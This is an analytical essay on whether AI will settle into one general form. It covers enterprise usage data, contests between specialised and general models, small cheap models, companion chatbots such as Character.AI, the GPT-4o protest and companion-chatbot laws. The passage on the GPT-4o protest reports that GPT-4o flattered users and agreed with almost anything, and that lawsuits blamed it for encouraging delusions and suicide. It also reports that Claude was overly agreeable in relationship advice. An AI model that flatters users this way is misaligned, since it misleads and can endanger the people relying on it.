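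The Azure records are better for this purpose because they show each company's usage. The share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to almost 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those that used several in June 2025 did more than 90 percent of their work with one. A substantial minority gave a second model at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were trying out alternatives rather than assigning different jobs to different models.

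Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models during this period. A company that used GPT-4o there and Claude elsewhere would appear to use only one model, while a company that used two OpenAI models would appear to use more than one. The figures are therefore better evidence of how companies divide work among one supplier's models than of how many suppliers they use.

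## Whether specialised systems still beat general ones

The usage records from OpenRouter and Azure show which models customers choose, but not which would have done the work best. Direct comparisons are better evidence of performance. In a fair comparison, a specialised system and a general one of the same age would do the same task on the same budget. Few published comparisons match both age and budget. Many therefore also compare new models with old ones, or expensive systems with cheap ones.

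### Programming contests

OpenAI ran one of the clearest contests between two of its own systems. In 2024 it wanted to compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming contest for school pupils with six problems worth 100 points each. It started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on programming problems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy that engineers then built around the result, called o1-ioi:

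1. Split each problem into the parts that earn separate points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model invent test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a scoring rule tuned on earlier olympiads.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so its method of selecting programs added nearly 60 points.

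OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. o3 wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 often checked a program by writing a second, slower one that was easy to get right and comparing their answers, although nobody had designed a checking procedure for it.

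Specialisation raised o1's rating on the contest website Codeforces from 1,673 to 2,214, a large gain for a model of that generation. The newer o3 surpassed that without specialisation, reaching 2,724. But OpenAI had used much more computing to train o3, and the paper doesn't list costs in dollars, so we can't tell which approach was better value.

General models have since advanced much further. In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed against the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, the software that runs a model and manages its attempts. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human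 programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the division for open-ended problems, which a human had narrowly won the year before. OpenAI says it doesn't train its systems for particular competitions.

A month later, a specialised system outscored the human champion of the 2026 IOI. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe how they adapted Nvidia's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra for the contest. The adapted model scored 535.4 out of 600. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as People's Daily confirms in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The organisers did not supervise the machine's run, which used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Ficek and colleagues don't report how any unadapted model did on the 2026 problems, so their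 result doesn't show that the specialised system beats general ones.

The tests on the 2025 problems are more useful here because they compare models on single attempts. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a network uses to produce each token, and determine roughly how much computing each token takes.

| Model | Active parameters | Score before contest training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
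| Nemotron-3-Nano | 3 billion | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55 billion | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, taught by GLM-5.2 | 55 billion | 45.5% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | not given | 66.0% | no contest training |

The general model scored highest, beating even the specialist trained on its answers. But the small specialist beat the unadapted Ultra with about an eighteenth of the active parameters. Contest training helped the small model far more than the large one, although the small model also received more of it.

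A hand-built strategy can also help a general model reach gold-medal level. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, reached the 2025 gold threshold with a strategy of generating many programs, grouping them and ranking the groups. OpenAI had found much the same method unnecessary for o3. Developers can reuse this kind of strategy with the next general model, so it doesn't become obsolete as quickly as a model trained for the contest.

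### Finance, medicine and mathematics

General models overtook specialised ones in finance and medicine as early as 2023. Bloomberg announced a 50-billion-parameter model trained on text that was about half financial. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out the same month with no special training in finance, did better on several public tests of financial reasoning but was worse at picking out the names of people and companies.

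Google adapted a general model for medicine to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5 percent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 without training it further. For each question, they gave the model similar questions with worked answers, ran it several times with the options in a different order, and took the most common answer. This costs several times as much per question as asking once, so the result is evidence about the best achievable score, not value for money.

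In mathematics, general models overtook the scores of specialised systems within a year. In July 2024, two purpose-built Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 on that year's problems, working in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

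Google had given its general model a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems, so the model was slightly specialised. This was little preparation compared with building a separate prover.

### Proteins, weather and driving

Specialised systems have a stronger position where the data are not language. AlphaFold, the protein program that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, became famous in 2020 by beating other specialised protein programs. DeepMind's weather model GenCast also became known for beating a specialised system. In 2024 it outperformed the European weather centre's leading physics-based forecast on about 97 percent of 1,320 measures. GenCast could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip.

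Neither result comes from a comparison with a general assistant. A chatbot can help someone use AlphaFold or look up GenCast's forecast without being able to replace either system.

However, broader models have become more competitive within these fields. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than programs built for particular combinations. Microsoft's Aurora is a single model of weather and oceans that can forecast air pollution, waves or cyclone paths after further training. Skills seem to carry over well between tasks that use the same kind of data, which suggests that scientists will use a few base models rather than a separate model for every problem.

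Driving is a mixed case, because it requires fast reactions to sensor data but also some understanding of what people on the street are doing. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Waymo adapted a Gemini model to plan a car's path from camera images. The adapted model did well on standard tests, but Waymo's researchers noted that it could handle only a few video frames, didn't use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing. If engineers could get a model like this to run fast enough in a car, driving software would be a specialised product built on a general model.

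### Small models for routine work

The best argument for specialised systems is now that they can do a job well enough at a low price, which is what most customers want.

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that agents waste money by using a large general model for every step. An agent that processes invoices may call its model thousands of times to extract a date or choose between four actions. Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. They make several claims for such models:

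- Serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, in delay, energy and computation.
- A developer can fine-tune one in a few GPU-hours, so teaching it a new behaviour takes a night rather than weeks.
- Software around the agent expects answers in an exact format, and a model trained on that format alone is less likely to deviate from it.
- Each call to the large model can be recorded and used to train the small model that will replace it.

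Researchers who favour small models would still use a large one where a task needs general reasoning or open conversation. They estimate that small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the large-model calls in three open-source agents, a figure cited in *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new processor. The obvious objection is that larger models of the same generation understand language better, which may matter even in narrow jobs.

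Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the proposal on Wactorz, a working home-automation system. They compared seven models running on a local machine with two hosted ones, using 280 cases from a household and an office. The table shows the percentage each got right, using the best local model for each step.

| Step | Best local model | Claude Sonnet 5 |
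|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of request | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Classify the home-control action | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| Choose the devices and commands | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the code for it | 84.0 | 100.0 |

Kasnesis and colleagues compared the best all-round local model with Sonnet case by case and found a statistically clear difference only in code writing. The other gaps could be chance, but this doesn't prove that the models are equally good. In choosing devices, for instance, Sonnet was right in five cases where the local model was wrong, and the reverse never happened.

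Choosing devices accounted for 81 percent of spending on hosted models. The step isn't especially difficult, but each request must list every device in the building, which takes about 28,000 tokens on average. In a live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues kept this and the other simple steps on local models and used Sonnet only for planning and code. This worked in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using Sonnet for everything. They left out three cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the model. The bill for the whole trial fell from $2.47 to $0.70.

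These figures don't include the cost of the local machine. The saving was about 3.8 cents per request, so a $4,000 machine would pay for itself after about 104,000 requests, ignoring electricity. A household making 50 requests a day would take almost six years to reach that number, while a hotel chain might take a few weeks.

Small models also failed in ways that an average score hides. When the requested device didn't exist, one model still tried to operate something in 87 percent of cases. Another never made this mistake, but only because it took no action on any request.

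Other tests show large savings. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) covers seven routine business tasks and finds that small models often do poorly when swapped into an agent designed for a large one. Once the software around them is adapted, they can match a large model at 8 percent of the cost. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading general model stays in charge of software-engineering tasks and hands the easy parts to a small one. The total cost falls to 38 percent of its previous level, even when the small model is paid for at market prices. The pair solves as many tasks as before, though the small model does much worse alone.

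However, a cheaper model can be the worse choice if it fails more often. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares a large and a small model on 40 agent tasks. With one set of instructions, the large model succeeded 26.7 percentage points more often and cost 2.7 cents more per task, or about 10 cents per additional success. With another, it succeeded 17.5 points more often and cost 3.3 cents more per task, or about 19 cents per additional success. The large model is the better choice when a finished task is worth more than the extra cost per success.

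Much of this evidence is about size rather than specialisation. The small models in the home-automation test are general models with no training for that task, and *Delegent* also works without any training. Nvidia's small contest model is better evidence for specialisation, because the same model did far worse before its specialised training. Belcak and colleagues may be right that cheap models will do most routine steps, but those could be a handful of small general models.

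### A market of agents

In *Economy of Minds* (June 2026), Qi, Su and colleagues tested what happens when specialists and a generalist compete for work. They built a population of agents that bid to take the next step in a task. At each step, every agent decides whether the situation suits it. Those that decide it does place bids, and the highest bidder acts.

Each winning agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, except the first, which pays the house. Suppose three agents bid 3, 5 and 8 in turn, and the last earns a reward of 10 for solving the task. The first pays 3 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives 10. All three profit, including the two that did not receive the reward. An agent that leaves the task in a hopeless state receives only a low bid from the next agent, and loses money.

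Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt and creates new ones by slightly changing the instructions of rich agents or trying to correct the faults of failed ones. The first time a new agent is eligible, it bids just above its competitors so that it gets at least one chance, and it never changes that bid.

In one test, Qi and colleagues had the agents answer financial questions using company filings, with 30 questions for training and 20 for testing. Each specialist could use only one of four tools. The population's score rose from 45 to 60 percent. A single agent with all four tools scored 45 percent, three fewer correct answers than the population's final score.

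They then added a generalist with all four tools to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training questions, but soon only one generalist was left. The group that specialised in searching filings and the group that specialised in searching the web each grew to between five and eight agents.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions changed. A specialist in company filings made the same few mistakes repeatedly, so its instructions came to include precise rules against them, such as checking the fiscal year and not confusing one division's figures with the whole company's. The generalist made many kinds of mistakes, so its instructions grew into a long list of general cautions, which made it safer but not the best at any particular step.

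This is a plausible account of how to divide up instructions, but it is weak evidence that different kinds of model will survive, because all the agents ran on the same frozen model and differed only in their instructions and tools. The generalist had to fit everything into one set of instructions, whereas a commercial assistant can load a different set for each job, so a general system can use specialised instructions if they work better.

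The auction may also have affected the result, because it gives the turn to the highest bidder, who may not be the most capable. Qi and colleagues prove that bids eventually come close to what a turn is worth, but the proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring, and this market had only 30 training questions. They also measured success partly by how many agents survived, which is different from the share of work each type did.

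Results from their other tests are mixed. On mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents scored 57.0 percent at best but averaged only 43.9, while a single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9. Xinlin Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of agents cost more for limited gains.

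### What protects a specialist

General models have usually overtaken specialised ones in peak performance on language, code and mathematics within a generation or two. But a large general model often doesn't give the best result per dollar, even for work it does better than anything else. A few features of a task seem to predict whether alternatives to large general models will stay in use, although the comparisons so far are too few and too unequal to give a firm rule.

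Whether a specialised system still beats a general one probably depends most on the type of data. A general language model has already learned a lot that helps it read contracts, but much less that helps it predict air pressure from a grid of measurements. Specialised models of weather and protein structure are therefore somewhat harder for general models to overtake than Bloomberg's financial model was. That advantage would shrink if companies trained general models on scientific data as heavily as they now train them on text.

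Cheap models suit tasks where each use is worth little, provided there are enough uses to cover the cost of setting them up. A small model works well for sorting a million emails, because a mistake does little harm and the savings add up. With a merger agreement, saving three cents would not justify the risk of an error.

A large model can be too slow for a task, whatever the budget. A car, for example, can't wait several seconds to react to a pedestrian. *Exstill* gives another example, the draft model, which guesses the next few tokens that a particular large model will produce. The large model then checks several guesses at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. The large model can't do the guessing itself, because the draft model only helps if it is faster than the large one.

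Automatic checking can favour either general or specialised systems. When a computer can check the answers, developers can reward a general model for correct ones during training and let it try repeatedly, which helps explain its progress in code and mathematics. But checking also helps cheap models, because a company can try one first and send only its failures to an expensive model. The checker itself is usually still a specialised program. Lean, for example, can verify a proof from any model, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it.

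Where a mistake could cause harm, a buyer needs evidence about the exact system it will use. A specialised system that does one thing is easier to test thoroughly, and a hospital that has tested one has a reason to keep it when a slightly better general model appears. But small models are not necessarily safer. In the home-automation results, the 2-billion-parameter version of one model family acted on two thirds of impossible requests, while the 4-billion-parameter version failed to act on 73 percent of possible ones.

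## How much people want entertainment and company from machines

A company buying a machine to forecast the weather can pick whichever scores best for the money, and its competitors will usually pick the same one. Nobody can score comedians that way, so entertainment is the hardest case for the view that machine intelligence will take one form.

People's tastes differ more in entertainment than in work. Two accountants want the same total, but one sister may love ghost stories while the other can't stand them. In Salop's model, a market has room for more products when buyers lose more from a poor match to their tastes. People also value variety itself, so they have little reason to own books by two novelists who write exactly alike.

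Novelty wears off, too. Suppose somebody gets 10 units of enjoyment from her first evening with one companion system and 6 from her first evening with another, and each further evening with the same system gives her a fifth less than the one before. A fourth evening with the better system would give her only 5.1, so she tries the other. Over ten evenings, she does best by spending six with the better system and four with the other. If her enjoyment never faded, just as a good spreadsheet stays useful, she would spend all ten with the better one.

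Even some people who expected efficiency to decide most things have made an exception for art. In a 1993 essay that Stross quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a computer network full of fast artificial minds, along with uploaded human minds that could barely keep up. He thought a few of these humans might find a niche making "human-flavored art", while more would feel economic pressure to streamline themselves. Moravec was writing about people, not products. But someone who holds the one-form view could concede a similar niche for odd machines without weakening that view much, if the niche were small.

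Varied tastes don't by themselves require varied machines, though. One general system can tell a ghost story and play a sarcastic pirate, much as one television shows thousands of programmes, so people who want new stories don't necessarily want new models. Whether a persona like the pirate counts as a separate kind of machine intelligence is another question.

### What the usage figures measure

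Play and company make up a small part of how people use general assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort messages by topic. Their sample was 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games or role-play. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the 0.4 percent includes messages from people who treated ChatGPT as a girlfriend.

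These figures are small even though people mostly use ChatGPT outside work. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. In many of these messages, people were looking things up or asking for practical advice, which are personal uses but not entertainment.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a higher figure, 11 percent of use, for a broader category called "expressing", which covers reflection, exploration and play. Some entertainment also falls under other categories. Somebody who asks for a silly poem about a colleague's cat is presumably doing it for fun, but the request may well count as writing.

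Anthropic's figures for its assistant, Claude, are similar. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9 percent of conversations were personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological purpose, mostly requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together came to less than 0.5 percent. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations but excluded story-writing, and they counted role-play only if the person had sent at least four messages. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1 percent, which Anthropic acknowledges is partly because it trains Claude to discourage it.

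The marketplace OpenRouter has very different figures. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on open models. Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter and the others for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. The topics come from a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts, and only from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A Google classifier assigns each prompt a topic based on its first 1,000 characters, and the study counts adult content as role-play.

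| Platform | Unit | Activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude, spring 2025 | Conversations | Companionship and role-play | Under 0.5% |
| OpenRouter's open models, from May 2025 | Tokens | Role-play | About 52% |

Part of the gap comes from measuring use in tokens, which makes long conversations look much bigger than short questions. When somebody chats with a character, the software usually sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message. If every exchange adds 300 tokens, the hundredth request contains 30,000, and the hundred requests together use about 1.5 million. A hundred separate questions of the same length would use only 30,000. Coding agents also send very long requests, though.

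The 52 percent also covers only open models, which carried about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025. Role-play on open models therefore made up roughly 17 percent of all tokens, and role-play on closed models would add to that. Demirer and colleagues put role-play at only about 15 percent of recent use across the whole marketplace. The vendor's figure may be high partly because most of its analyses leave out prompts that fit no clear category.

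Most of the remaining gap probably reflects differences in who uses each service and what its makers allow. On OpenRouter, more than 80 percent of Claude's tokens went to programming and technology, while role-play, casual chat and other entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because they often have weaker content filters and developers can adapt them to a character. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late autumn.

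In 2021, OpenAI required the maker of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, to filter out sexual content involving children. The filter also blocked innocent passages, and angry players left. Some founded a rival, NovelAI, on an open model. A low share of role-play on a closed assistant may therefore reflect the assistant's rules as much as what people want.

Surveys count people instead of messages, which makes the demand look larger still. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* contrasts the ChatGPT study with a survey in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction. Both can be right, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot once a month counts in the survey but adds little to a count of messages. The ChatGPT study also left out minors.

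The 2026 updates don't establish how much company people want. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer accounts kept falling through December 2025, in a sample of 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6 percent of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The 2.9 percent figure from a year earlier used a different measure, so the higher number doesn't show growth. People who ask whether to take a job also want advice more than company.

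Growth is clearer for pictures. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. It accounts for 7.8 percent of messages worldwide and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. The category includes analysing and finding images as well as making them, so it covers both a photograph of a broken boiler and a portrait of the family dog.

### Character.AI and its models

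Character.AI is a companion system where users write descriptions of characters for other users to chat with. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has said that people spend an average of 80 minutes a day there. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. It also reports that Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, most of them from Generation Z or younger.

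Such a product should be good evidence for the many-kinds view, and at first it was. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on conversational AI at Google, opened it to the public in 2022. They trained their own base models because, the company later explained, the product they wanted required the company to do everything itself. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes one family of these models, Kaiju, which the company designed for engaging conversation and low running costs. Kaiju was specialised for entertainment from the base model up, and it had millions of users.

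That changed in August 2024, when Google bought a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired both founders. Character.AI said at the time, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, that many more trained models had become available, and that it would use other companies' models more and spend more on adapting them. In 2025 it moved towards open models, and its researchers published software they had first written to fine-tune DeepSeek V3.

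If Character.AI's figures are roughly right, the company replaced its own base model with adapted ones, such as PipSqueak, without losing what its customers came for. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* repeats the company's claim that, in tests of its new models, people spent 22 percent more time on the platform and came back for 13 percent more sessions. These figures measure use, which isn't the same as enjoyment.

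The number of models then shrank further. RoboRhythms' *DeepSqueak vs PipSqueak 2 After Character AI May Update*, a post on a hobbyist's blog, reports that the older chat styles disappeared in May 2026, leaving free users with PipSqueak 2 and subscribers with both that and DeepSqueak. Nastia, a rival companion service with an obvious interest in the matter, attributes the removal to costs. If these accounts are right, the platform's many characters, including pirates, therapists and vampires, now run mainly on two models.

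Some people missed Character.AI's early models, and somebody has trained a model called Chen-9B to imitate one of them, including its eccentricities. According to Featherless' *Chen-9B*, the model starts from an open Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and learns from Character.AI's recorded output. A small product for so few people is possible only because it costs so little to train someone else's model to copy a manner.

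Whether companion systems have a large share of AI use depends on whether one counts messages or money. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts Character.AI at more than 1 billion queries a day, compared with ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages. Sacra sells research to investors, so its figures should be treated with some care. Only about 10 million of the ChatGPT messages (0.4 percent) were games or role-play. If a query is roughly a message, role-play made up about 29 percent of the two products' combined traffic. If only half the queries were messages from people, the share was about 17 percent.

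Sacra also puts Character.AI's recurring revenue at $30 million a year, or $1.50 per monthly user. OpenAI was earning at a rate of $24 billion a year in spring 2026, about 800 times as much. The dates don't match exactly, but no reasonable correction would close that gap. If ChatGPT and Character.AI are treated as a two-product market, the effective number of products is about 1.7 by messages and 1.0 by revenue. People evidently want a lot of company from machines as long as it is nearly free, which leaves companion products in a weak position when chips are scarce.

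### The protest over GPT-4o

The other famous case involved ChatGPT, a general assistant. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, which had been the usual model for more than a year. GPT-5 was better by most technical measures, but many users were upset. They complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman admitted that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies.

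This is evidence that customers won't simply follow the most capable system. The protesters could use a better model from the same company at the same price, but they wanted the old one for its manner. OpenAI had built GPT-4o as a general assistant, and some of its users had come to use it for company.

Part of what they liked was probably a defect. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything. In later lawsuits, plaintiffs blamed the model for encouraging delusions and suicide. Anthropic's Claude has had a milder version of the same problem. It was too agreeable in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all conversations in which people sought guidance. Anthropic then created training examples to correct this, and the next model was too agreeable about half as often in such conversations.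 That is surely an improvement, but people who want a machine to take their side in every quarrel now have to use a different one.

In the longer term, OpenAI responded by letting people adjust the general system. In November 2025 it gave ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including friendly, candid, quirky and cynical. In January 2026 it announced that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and on February 13 it removed the model from ChatGPT for good, despite renewed protests.

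The 0.1 percent figure understates the demand. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so if one user in twenty pays, about 2 percent of those who could choose it still did. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent is also several hundred thousand people, which would be plenty for a small company. But GPT-4o is a closed model, so no small company could buy or run it. Its admirers could only imitate its manner on another base model, as Chen-9B does with the old Character.AI.

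### Videos and playable worlds

OpenAI's Sora app was the largest attempt so far to sell AI purely as amusement. People typed a description and got a short video with sound, which could feature themselves or a consenting friend. They could also scroll through videos others had made. It passed a million downloads in less than five days in autumn 2025, but downloads were already falling when OpenAI decided to close it.

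Falling downloads are consistent with the novelty wearing off, but they don't prove it, because downloads measure new users and can fall while existing users stay. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, also estimated that spending in the app fell by about a third in January, which is better evidence that people were losing interest.

ChatGPT got a new image generator in April 2026, the month after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, and the share of multimedia messages in ChatGPT rose. A general assistant can evidently meet some of the demand for invented images, which supports the one-form view at the level of products. It is much less clear that the same people wanted both Sora's videos and ChatGPT's images, since a ten-second video of a friend in a made-up scene isn't much like a birthday card.

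Interactive worlds may need a different kind of base model. Google's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as somebody moves through it, so it has to predict the next view after each step or turn. In January 2026 Google opened a prototype built on it to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. The prototype, which limits visits to a minute, is more a demonstration than a game. But a language model that writes excellent adventure stories can't generate scenes this way by itself, so entertainment could support separate base models for pictures and movement, even if one kind of model handles all the conversation.

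### Near-human or openly alien

In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, Kelly expects people to deal with thousands of species of AI, some like working animals and some like visitors from another planet. He thinks people will keep other humans as their friends, co-workers and lovers. If a call centre replaced its staff with voices that sounded exactly human, he thinks customers would rather talk to "a really intelligent alien", because the small gap between real and fake feels weird in a machine made to pass as a person. He therefore expects designers to make AI more alien over time.

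The claim about friends and lovers has turned out wrong for a sizeable minority. People grieved for GPT-4o, and millions of people talk to invented characters. The claim may be right for most people, since so few conversations with general assistants are about companionship, though their makers' rules keep that number down.

Kelly's reason for expecting alien machines overlooks that a machine can be open about being a machine and still talk like a person. Users of Character.AI know that the vampire they are talking to is software, so they don't get the unpleasant surprise he describes, and they seem to enjoy its human manner. He may be right that people dislike discovering that a voice on the telephone was fake. That would give companies a reason to disclose what their machines are, but they could do so without making the machines any stranger.

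Kelly's remarks about pets have held up better. He predicted that AIs would have recognisable personalities and that people would prefer one individual to another of the same type, which fairly describes the protest over GPT-4o. Chen-9B, with its preserved eccentricities, also fits the prediction. But neither case shows much demand for alien minds. A proper test would offer the same abilities at the same price in both a humanlike and an openly alien manner. Customers have little chance to choose the alien one while nearly every popular chatbot talks like an agreeable person.

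### What the law allows

Demand shapes products only where companies can legally meet it. Character.AI made its largest product change because of the threat of liability. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company decided to end open-ended chats for users under 18 after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. According to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, it first limited them to two hours a day, then began to shut them out in November. It offered them guided interactive stories instead, a different kind of product that is closer to a game than a confidant.

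California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for them. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

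The law allows companion systems, but its exceptions favour some designs over others. A video game character is exempt if it can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A character that can also chat about the player's divorce isn't exempt. The definition of a companion depends on what a system can do, not what its maker calls it, so a general assistant with a warm manner and a long memory may well count as one.

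Rules like these also raise the fixed cost of a product. In the invented example of a shared base, each product had a fixed cost of $1 million a year and the market supported 63 products. If compliance added $500,000 a year, Salop's formula would give about 52. The added expense would barely affect OpenAI, and the companies that left would mostly be small ones with unusual products.

China's rules on humanlike interaction services, in force since July 15, 2026, regulate product design more closely. They cover AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have forbidden companies to design products to replace human contact or create dependence. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional company.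 It also barred services from impersonating an elderly user's relatives. That last rule would keep one kind of AI, the imitation son or daughter, from the customers who might be most willing to pay for it.

The rules had visible effects before they began to apply. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. Both large companies have general assistants to protect, and presumably decided that letting users make their own companions was not worth the legal risk.

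Such laws apply to whoever operates a service, so they do much less to restrict someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home. A model of Chen-9B's size fits on a good home computer, where no operator will interrupt the conversation after two hours. Forbidden kinds of companion can therefore remain in use for a long time, but only by a few people, since most won't install a model themselves.

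## Whether different products are different underneath

The pirate and therapist characters on Character.AI can run on the same model, so they are unlikely to differ much underneath. Rival companies' assistants are harder to judge because they run on separate base models, which may still be nearly alike.

Researchers have compared models' answers, their mistakes and the way they represent things internally. Models that are similar in one of these ways may differ in the others. Outputs alone don't establish whether two models use the same mechanism. Two programs can put a list in the same order even if one compares items in pairs and the other counts how often each value occurs, and a single network can write a sermon or a limerick depending on its instructions.

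### Answers to open questions

Two good models should both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, so agreement on facts is little evidence that they are alike underneath. Questions with many good answers make a better test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer every request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. To compare answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score for two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

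When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's 50 answers to one request also had an average similarity above 0.8.

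But unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because two people describing the same phone case will sound more alike than one describing a phone case and one describing a new religion. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore took the original answers of 43 of the models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. The figure in the original study was 61 percent, two to three times as high, so some of the effect remains.

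The remaining evidence mainly shows that each model repeats itself, because the 61 percent figure comes from pairs of answers by the same model. Between different models, average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what one would expect from different ideas on the same subject. On this measure, the least similar models may hardly be converging, though the most similar ones probably are.

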